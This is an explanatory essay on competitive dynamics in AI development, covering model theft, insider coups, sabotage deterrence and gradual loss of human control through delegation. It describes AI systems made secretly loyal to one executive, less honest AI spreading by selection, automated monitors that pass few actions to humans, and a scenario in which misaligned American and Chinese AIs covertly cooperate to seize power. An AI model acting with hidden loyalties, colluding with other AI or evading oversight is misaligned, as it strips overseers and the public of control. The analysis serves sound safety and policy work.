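Careful actors might start with most of the world's resources and still lose them to someone more aggressive. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, describes an assumption that would rule this out. The assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources would have an equivalent plan that gained about as much. This influence is flexible, like money or computing power, so its holders can acquire it first and decide later how to use it.

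The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a plan that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan. They can't both win, so the second player can't have such a plan. This is only an analogy for AI, but if it holds, humans who begin with 90 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep about 90 per cent of the influence, however ruthless the AI was.

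Christiano introduced the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he lists ways it could fail. For example, alignment may be too hard, and people can't copy a plan that relies on very capable AI if they can't make such an AI share their goals. People are also physically fragile and open to persuasion, so an AI may be able to attack them in ways they can't use against it.

Humans can also lose influence if they care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Suppose humans control 90 per cent of resources but use only half of them to gain long-term influence, while the AI uses all of its 10 per cent. The AI then gets 10 parts out of 55, or about 18 per cent, of that influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. He worries more that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would increase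 the AI's share more than leaving those resources unused.

Wei Dai, replying on the same forum, argued that the difficulty is more basic. An AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users wouldn't need to understand it. They could ask an AI to gain resources for them and keep them in control, and the AI would know as much as any unaligned system about which resources are useful. Dai and another commenter still found it unclear whether such an AI would follow the user's present views or the views the user would hold after long reflection. Christiano's reply works only if that question has a good answer, because users would find it hard to check an AI that acts on a prediction of what they would eventually want.

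The assumption is less reassuring in a race between developers. Alder can copy Birch's aggressive selling to win customers, but if Birch gains three months by skipping its tests, Alder can match that only by skipping its own, and then it is no longer the careful developer. Copying Birch also does not protect Alder from a disaster that harms them both.

Dai suggests that if careful actors can't keep up, it might make more sense to persuade the world's governments to coordinate, or to seek an advantage large enough to take over the world and prevent anyone from building an unaligned AI. A developer that sought such an advantage would have a safety argument for racing, and its rivals would have good reason to fear it.

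## Theft, takeover from within and sabotage

An actor can gain control of a powerful AI system without building it. A thief can copy the system, or an insider at the company can make it obey only them. A hostile state can also disable it. These threats can affect developers long before anyone carries them out, because a company that expects to lose its lead has less reason to use that lead to work on safety.

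### What a thief gains and still lacks

Stealing a model avoids most of the cost of making one. RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs computers and the model's architecture (its basic design), which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

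RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both were much weaker than today's best models, so those leaks are weak evidence of how much harm a leak could do now.

A thief may still lack the computers to use a stolen model at scale. The Transformer article *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. According to the article, OpenAI plans to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. Even with the same weights, DeepSeek could run only about one copy for every eight of OpenAI's.

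A stolen model also falls behind as its developer keeps improving the original, and the thief may not have the staff to keep up. That shortage matters less as AI takes over more of the research, because the stolen model can then do some of the work itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers, therefore focuses on a company that is close to fully automating AI research.

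A rival that steals research know-how can train its own model without stealing any weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can reveal a valuable technique. Know-how is harder to protect than weights, which are large files in known places, because it is also in messages, documents and people's heads, and much of it moves legally when staff change jobs.

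### How well developers protect their weights

RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading institutions, such as state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

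The definitions draw on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed more about what weak attackers could do than about what strong attackers could do. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a level 5 operation is equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Developers don't say exactly where they are on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, could offer only a personal estimate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter standard was suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". That sounds close to level 3, but the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness for dangers including the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

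Level 5 is still a goal. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, it cited RAND's judgement that this level was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the task force's draft. A leading state could therefore probably steal the weights of at least some frontier models today if it made this a top priority.

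Better protection would slow research. The draft standard would disconnect the network used for training from the outside world and limit how much data could leave the part that holds the weights. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how from the most capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication.

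A developer has a stronger commercial reason to pay for security than to reduce a risk that everyone shares, because a theft could take the most valuable thing it owns. But the developer's losses don't include the harm a thief might do to everyone else, so it may still spend too little. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level of security.

### Learning from a model's answers

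A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In a standard technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This becomes a form of extraction when the stronger model belongs to a competitor that hasn't consented.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a September advisory from three US agencies, including the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about this. They dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the extracted data.

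The advisory is better evidence that extraction happened on a large scale than that it explains China's progress. Transformer wrote in July that nobody knows how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came from extraction and how much from its developers' ingenuity. *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*, in The Daily Upside, reports that experts disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on extraction.

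Extraction usually gives a rival less than theft does. The copying model learns only what the original model's answers reveal, and its developer still needs chips to train it. Extraction also requires access to the original model, so a company that fears it has a reason to keep its best model in-house. Doing so works against competitive deployment but hides the company's progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's progress.

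### Open weights and the value of a pause

No one needs to steal or extract a model whose developer publishes its weights. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If the same lag applies to dangerous abilities, a safeguard on a leading company's model protects the public for only about four months before similar abilities are available without it. Particular abilities may spread faster or slower than this average.

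How much a pause could achieve also depends on the disputed question of how much followers gain from extraction. Suppose the leading companies are four months ahead and release nothing for six months. If open-weight developers make all their progress independently, they end up two months ahead of anything the leaders have released. If half their progress depends on copying new releases, they advance at half speed and are still a month behind. If all of it does, the gap stays at four months. A pause by the leaders is therefore most effective when followers depend most on copying them, and American officials who blame Chinese progress on copying are, perhaps unintentionally, making a case that a pause would work.

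Open-weight models also help people defend themselves. The Daily Upside reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 against the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face then signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

### How a shorter lead causes haste

The threat of theft can make it risky to delay a release for safety testing, even for a developer with a comfortable lead. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, is six months ahead, and the main prize goes to whoever releases a model first. Without the threat of theft, Alder can test for three months and still be sure of winning. But if there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a thief copies the model and releases it immediately, Alder has a 27 per cent chance of losing the prize if it tests for three months, and a 41 per cent chance if it tests for five.

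If Alder responds by rushing, it may also neglect security. At a monthly theft risk of 20 per cent, the chance of losing the prize during three months of testing rises to 49 per cent, which makes testing even harder to justify. Better security that cut the monthly risk to 5 per cent would lower that chance to 14 per cent, so spending on security also makes it easier to take time for safety work.

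Fear of theft causes haste mainly when a short lead can bring a lasting advantage, such as customers who never leave or military dominance. If Alder only earned a steady income while it was ahead, the chance of theft would make each month of early release worth less on average, because a thief might end the lead anyway.

A shorter lead can also make governments more anxious. According to Transformer, the release of Kimi K3 threw Washington "into a panic", although the model still lagged behind the American frontier. Officials discussed sanctions and described extraction as stealing. An anxious government may be less willing to let its own companies wait.

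### Taking control from inside

Strict security can create another danger by reducing the number of people with access to a powerful system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a few company or government leaders could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. They list security among the reasons such leaders might give for demanding exclusive access.

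Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and workers can go on strike. OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023, when their threat to leave helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. If AI had been doing their jobs, the threat would have had little effect. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI would remove this check in three ways.

**Open loyalty to a leader.** A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Under pressure from a foreign rival, the armed forces might deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the president that human soldiers would have refused, even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots were built.

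**Secret loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while actually working for one person. A chief executive who has replaced most of a company's researchers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The company might eventually sell one of these successors to the army, with the hidden loyalty intact. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues say the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover.

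**Exclusive access.** A small group might keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign. Davidson and colleagues estimate very roughly how much labour this could provide. The largest AI company might have computers capable of 10²³ operations a second by 2030, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. Even a million copies would be a workforce that nobody outside the company could match without similar AI.

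These three dangers reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide secret loyalties from auditors, or to work out how to get systems loyal to them into the army.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how exclusive access could arise from an ordinary commercial lead. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the few months separating the top companies could become an enormous difference in ability. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

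### Could safeguards prevent a coup?

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger. The last column shows how each might fail.

| Danger | Main safeguards | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup; no one commands enough military AI to stage one | Officials may disagree about what is legal, or make exceptions in a crisis |
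| Secret loyalty | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security that binds senior executives too | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company, or too little access |
| Exclusive access | Several independent bodies share the best AI; armies buy from several suppliers | Wider access may help thieves and misusers |

They also advise governments to avoid putting AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

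One objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as outside oversight or contract terms that the AI itself enforces. They also think a leader may consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appears, so safeguards could prevent the thought from arising.

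Sceptics can also point out that coups have been rare in stable democracies, which is good evidence that existing checks work, but many of them depend on people whose jobs AI might take. A better reason to doubt the argument is that it requires AI that outperforms the best human experts and, in its military version, robots that can replace soldiers. If armies adopt such robots slowly, legislators will have time to set rules. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so their argument shows that a coup could become easier but not how likely one is.

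An attempt to seize total control could also end with everyone, including the plotter, losing control to the AI. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI removes many of the people who could have stopped that AI if it had goals of its own. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

Some safeguards conflict with other attempts to make AI safer. Keeping several companies about equally capable would prevent any one from dominating, but Cotra notes that closer competition leaves less time to make AI safe. She prefers requiring companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An independent body would check that they did both.

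Cotra's first rule would prevent exclusive access by requiring companies to deploy their models. A company could no longer use a dangerous model for research while keeping it off the market, and rivals would find it easier to extract the model's abilities. The company could avoid deployment by not using the model at all, but it would lose much more that way than by delaying a product.

The rule about obeying the law has fewer drawbacks, but it may conflict with the appeals court's view that training Claude to refuse tasks was a form of manipulation. If, against the Pentagon's wishes, a developer made a military model refuse illegal orders, the Pentagon might use the same reasoning to exclude it. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring such refusals.

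### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that cannot steal or match a rival's AI may try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

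A country that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could lose control of a system that then kills everyone, or keep control and use the system to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. The researchers think this standoff already exists and only needs careful maintenance.

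*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against relying on a voluntary pause, because militaries want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily see the site and China would have strong reasons to attack it before the project succeeded.

The payoff table for racing shows how convincing the threat of sabotage has to be. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back, and racing alone is worth 4. If these are treated as real quantities, and a country whose project is disabled gets 1, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in three. But if a country believes that winning would let it dominate the world, and values this at 10 instead of 4, the chance has to exceed 78 per cent. The threat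 must therefore be most reliable against the countries that are most tempted to race. Rivals who also believe that the winner would dominate the world would be more willing to carry out the threat.

### What the threat needs

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can detect dangerous projects, agree on which ones are unacceptable, reach them, and disable them without starting a wider war.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, so rivals need to detect the project early. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a tenfold speed-up in research could fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, if a rival took three months to notice a project, confirm its suspicions and act, the project would meanwhile make two and a half years of normal progress. Rivals would rely on spying at first, and then on inspections,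 perhaps by AI systems that could report a breach without revealing secrets.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states can measure each other's AI strength accurately. AI strength is harder to gauge than numbers of planes or missiles, and even developers' own tests of what their models can do are often wrong. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether its operators are serving customers or designing a superintelligence.

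**Agreed thresholds.** Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, as distinct from research that AI only assists. In practice, companies hand over the work gradually, so there may be no clear moment to object. A rival that objects too early may attack an ordinary business, but if it waits for full automation, it may have only weeks to act.

Ordinary data centres can't currently withstand missile attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But destroying a data centre doesn't erase what its researchers know, and another site may hold a copy of the weights. Rendall and colleagues say that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and that eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible. An attack might only delay the programme,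 in which case the attacker would have to keep attacking.

The draft standard for level 5 security would make this problem worse, because it is meant to keep even the best-resourced states out of a developer's systems. A country that met it could protect its models from theft but would also weaken its rivals' power to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar danger in fortified data centres, which they compare to missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection against terrorists and other rogue actors, but it may be hard to keep those groups out while leaving systems vulnerable to a rival state.

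To control escalation, the proposal sets out a ladder that starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Each side would say in advance what it might do at each stage, so that neither mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. States would also build large data centres away from cities.

Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it may also be a weaker deterrent, because a victim that blames a technical fault doesn't know it has been punished. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could also lead a country to enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Open attacks send a clearer message, but a nuclear-armed government might doubt that its rival would dare to carry them out.

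Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of such attacks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis looks for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine the risks of preventive attack in a RAND working paper.

The threat of sabotage could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project and finish it quickly, which leaves less time for safety work. An attack might also damage the monitoring that keeps a dangerous system under control. These risks are greatest when one side thinks it can finish before its rival notices, and smallest when both sides can see each other's work.

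### An agreement backed by the threat

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed cooperation between the United States and China backed by threats of this kind. An agreement could define unacceptable projects and let inspectors look for them, so that neither side had to guess. The threat of sabotage would give both sides a reason to comply even if no court could force them to.

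Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a standoff to lead to more cooperation, since a state that lets inspectors in is less likely to suffer a mistaken attack. They mention joint off-switches, which would let states stop dangerous projects together. If either country could use such a switch alone, neither would have to attack the other's data centres, but each could also halt the other's economy by mistake or as blackmail. If both had to agree, a country that wanted to race could refuse to use the switch.

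Even with an agreement, the threat of sabotage would work only if each side could still reach the other's projects and was willing to risk escalation. It would also do little about a company whose government hadn't noticed its project. Inspectors would therefore need access to private developers as well as state projects, and both governments would need the legal power to stop projects that the inspectors found.

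## How competitors lose control by handing decisions to AI

Competing firms and armies may hand one decision after another to AI because it can decide faster or more cheaply, until people can no longer change the course of events. Humans can lose control this way even if nobody steals a system, plots a coup or sabotages a rival, and even if each system does roughly what its owner asked.

### Two firms and an approval step

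Suppose two freight companies, Cedar and Dogwood, use AI to make offers to customers who need lorries. The AI prepares an offer in one minute, and an employee then spends nine minutes checking it. Customers usually take the first reasonable offer, so if one company skips the check, it wins most of the business.

The companies compete for 100 a day. They split it evenly if they are equally fast, but if one is faster, it takes 80. A company pays 10 a day if it employs people to check offers. If it doesn't, it loses 15 a day in refunds and lost loads because of the AI's mistakes. The table shows daily profits, with Cedar's first.

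| | Dogwood checks | Dogwood doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar checks** | 40, 40 | 10, 65 |
| **Cedar doesn't check** | 65, 10 | 35, 35 |

Each company earns 25 more by skipping the check, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it, and each earns 35 instead of the 40 it would have earned if both had kept the check. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between racing developers, although neither company set out to reduce human control.

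Better AI makes it more tempting to skip checks. If the AI becomes twice as fast, a company that checks offers responds in 9.5 minutes instead of 10, while one that doesn't check responds in 30 seconds instead of 60.

Once both companies have stopped checking, they move the checkers to other jobs, and new staff never learn to price a load. Customers come to expect an answer within a minute. If Cedar brought the checks back alone, its profit would fall from 35 to 10 a day. If both companies brought them back together, each would gain 5 a day. Retraining that costs each company 500 would then pay for itself in 100 days, but if the cost rises to 5,000 because nobody remembers how to do the work, it would take 1,000 days. Bringing back the checks becomes too expensive for a company acting alone almost immediately, and may eventually become too expensive even if both act together.

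The outcome depends on how much speed is worth. If the faster company took only 54 of the 100, both would keep checking. A company could also check only the largest tenth of its offers and still answer in 1.9 minutes on average. That would catch a disastrous contract, but not the harm from thousands of small decisions, such as every company's AI dropping the same unprofitable towns.

### How much AI companies already delegate

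Some of the best figures on delegation to AI concern AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude leads the task and completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached AL5.

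The figure describes who carries out tasks, judged from Slack messages and other work records, so it doesn't mean that Claude makes a quarter of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic notes that it used its own models as raters. Those models could overstate or understate Claude's part. Still, moderate errors wouldn't explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, unless the records or the raters' standards also changed.

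Human supervision also changes at this scale, because people can't practically check every decision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and its monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Spending ten seconds on each decision would take about 2.8 million hours, or roughly 17,000 people working full-time for a month.

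Anthropic uses automated monitors instead of asking employees to approve every action. One monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. People therefore supervise the work but see very few actions. This may be safer than relying on approvals from tired employees, but it makes human control depend on how well the monitors select those 50 cases.

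The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. This is the same problem the freight companies had with their nine-minute check, on a larger scale. It gives Anthropic a reason to review less, though it isn't evidence that the company has done so.

Outsiders have trouble measuring the effects of delegation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown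 Calls* (2026). Competition can therefore hide these effects even when a company invites an outside assessment.

The estimate is also uncertain. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the size of the speed-up. The company's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI plausibly explains the increase. Before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

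Experts disagree about where this leads. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by a research centre at Georgetown University, says some observers expect full automation and weaker human control, while others see only an extension of ordinary software tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors might make loss of control more likely. None of this evidence shows that competition caused companies to delegate research to AI, because a company without competitors would also want cheaper research.

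### An economy that runs without people

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how the same thing that happened to the freight companies could happen to a whole economy. Critch worked with Stuart Russell on the theorem about jointly owned AI.

In his story, companies buy AI that helps managers, then find that it can do nearly all the managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

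Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they can't stop the companies, whose facilities they depend on. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details hardly matter. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do. Regulators might keep up for a while by demanding detailed reports, but countries with looser rules then attract the automated companies and grow quickly. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In this version, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

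He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant stops and doesn't depend on who performs each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and anyone can take the lead. If he is right, fixing or closing one company wouldn't prevent the disaster, because another would take its place. To prevent it, people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

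One objection is that an AI with the shareholders' goals would spend money on the farmland and clean air they need to survive, and would tell the board if the company was heading for disaster. Critch answers that boards would already have told their automated chief executives to consult them less often, because meetings slow the company down. Boards would do this even after the AI warned that its decisions would fit their wishes less closely, and even though each board wished the others would stop.

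Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each of an AI's decisions has a 99.99 per cent chance of matching its owner's wishes, the chance that 10,000 in a row all match is only 37 per cent. A few scattered mistakes would do little harm, so his story depends on mistakes that push consistently towards more production and on owners who don't correct them.

Another objection is that looking after people would cost little. Suppose two automated firms earn 20 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends 1 per cent of its earnings on human needs. After 50 years the second firm is still 92 per cent as large as the first. If it spent half its earnings on human needs, it would be only about 1 per cent as large. Critch accepts that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thinks that firms that ignore human values could gain a large advantage early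 on. His argument is therefore most convincing if consulting people is expensive, even if supporting them costs little.

### Selection for AI that spreads

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, uses evolution to explain a similar outcome. Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build new models from their most successful ones and imitate their rivals' models.

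An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid being caught. If the second earns more for its users, it may spread, even if nobody wanted a less honest AI. Systems that are hard to switch off, for example because a power grid relies on them, may also last longer than others. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at the expense of others, without implying that the system has any malice.

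How soon this becomes a problem depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the less scrupulous kind of AI starts with 1 per cent of the market. If its sales grow 10 per cent faster than those of the honest kind each quarter, it takes about 12 years to reach half the market, which gives buyers and regulators time to react. If they grow 50 per cent faster, it takes less than three years.

Selection can also favour obedience. People bred dogs to be friendlier than wolves, and businesses generally want AI that follows instructions. Hendrycks doubts that developers have much choice, though, because those that reject the most competitive systems fall behind. Competition will probably remove the faults that buyers can see while rewarding profitable ones that go unnoticed.

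### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and co-authors (2025) extend the argument beyond business. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives within the economy, culture and states could cause each to drift away from what people want. People would then be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, even without an AI takeover.

In Critch's story, governments try to restrain the companies and fail, whereas here a government may itself lose the motive to serve its people. If it collected most of its taxes from automated firms and used AI to do the work of officials and soldiers, it would need its citizens' cooperation less. Culture could also change if AI produced most of what people read and watched and competed mainly for their attention.

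Kulveit and co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People's share of influence could shrink while they live better than ever, which makes the early stages of disempowerment hard to recognise as a problem. The philosopher Adam Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for a future in which AI plays the main part in deciding what happens to humanity. He distinguishes this from domination, in which AI actively exercises power over people.

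The argument is hard to test because it describes the direction of change but not how far it will go. People have lost direct control over many things, including how their food is grown, and gained more than they lost. With food, other people still run the farms, and voters can change farming laws. Delegation to AI would be different if those people lost control too.

### Armies that need AI against AI

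Armed forces may find it even harder than companies to keep people in charge, because an army that insists on human approval might lose a war, while a freight company that does so loses customers. Cotra points out that developers already need AI to find and fix software flaws quickly enough, because attackers can also use AI to find them. By the same logic, she expects every country's armed forces to depend entirely on AI to protect them against other countries' AI.

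Haste could also start a war by accident. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems indicated that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false and didn't pass it on. Hendrycks describes a future in which AI commands the response on both sides. One side's system mistakes a malfunction for an attack and retaliates, and the other side's system responds. The war ends before people understand what caused it.

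Suppose two countries' forces each have a 10 per cent chance a year of a serious false alarm. If AI retaliates every time, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years is 88 per cent. If human officers catch nine in ten false alarms, the chance falls to 18 per cent. But each country may still drop human review, because it may fear that waiting for an officer would leave it defenceless against a real attack.

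The race ending of *AI 2027* describes a more deliberate loss of control. As Cotra explains, the American and Chinese AI systems are both severely misaligned, and they cooperate to take power from both governments. They don't need to share a goal to benefit from cooperating. If each system values complete success at 100 and expects only 5 from continued service, a joint takeover with a 50% chance of success and an equal split of the gains is worth 25 to each.

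Such a deal would still be difficult. The systems would need to communicate unnoticed and trust each other to keep the bargain, and either could reveal the plan to its government. The scenario also assumes that both developers failed to align their AI. Cotra suggests that these failures might happen together because both countries are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and that training could reward behaviour that undermines human control.

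### Which accounts need misaligned AI?

| Account | What pushes humans out | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's automated economy | Firms that consult people less grow faster | Disputed. Critch thinks imperfect alignment is enough, while critics see ordinary misalignment |
| Hendrycks on selection | Less constrained AI spreads faster | Not at first, but selection produces it |
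| Hendrycks on accidental war | AI retaliates before people can intervene | No, a malfunction is enough |
| Kulveit and co-authors | The economy, culture and states stop depending on people | No, the incentives on institutions are enough |
| *AI 2027* race ending | Both sides' AI systems join forces | Yes, on both sides |
| Cotra on armed forces | Armies can't defend themselves without AI | No, though misalignment makes it worse |

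Research that made AI reliably loyal to its users would prevent the *AI 2027* ending. It would probably help with the first two accounts, but would do little to stop two loyal systems from fighting an accidental war. An account isn't more likely just because it doesn't need misaligned AI. The accounts about the economy and the state need competition to continue for years without people restoring the limits they had removed, and the replies below give reasons to think people might restore them.

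### Could people take the decisions back?

One reply is that well-aligned AI would help people escape the trap. Cedar's system could tell its managers that both companies are losing 5 a day, draft an agreement with Dogwood to restore the checks, and help verify that each side keeps to it. More capable AI might find agreements that human negotiators would miss. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, owners with loyal AI could also keep roughly their share of influence as the economy became automated.

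This reply is serious because it addresses the failure to cooperate that Critch's story depends on. But a warning alone wouldn't change what either company earns, and in Critch's version the boards receive the warning and carry on. Competition law may also forbid rivals to agree to slow down their service. AI loyal to Cedar could help Cedar break the agreement as well as make it, so verification would have to work even against capable systems trying to defeat it.

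People would also keep their legal powers. Shareholders could dismiss a board, and a government could order a system off the market, as the US government effectively did with Claude Fable 5. Customers who lost Fable could turn to other models and their own staff, but it would be much harder to switch off an AI that ran hospitals and banks if no employees could take over. Each year of dependence would make these legal powers harder to use, even if the powers themselves never changed.

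Legal ownership is also different from control. In Chin and colleagues' terms, shareholders who receive dividends but can't change what the economy does have lost control at that level. Many people with pensions are already in a similar position and don't consider it a catastrophe, but they can rely on human fund managers, regulators and courts to notice if something goes badly wrong.

Liability could prevent some of this delegation. In the freight example, unchecked mistakes cost each company 15 a day, and each would keep its checks if that figure rose above 40. If those mistakes also did 30 a day of damage to other people and courts made the company pay for it, mistakes would cost the company 45 a day, and it would do better to keep the checks whatever its rival did.

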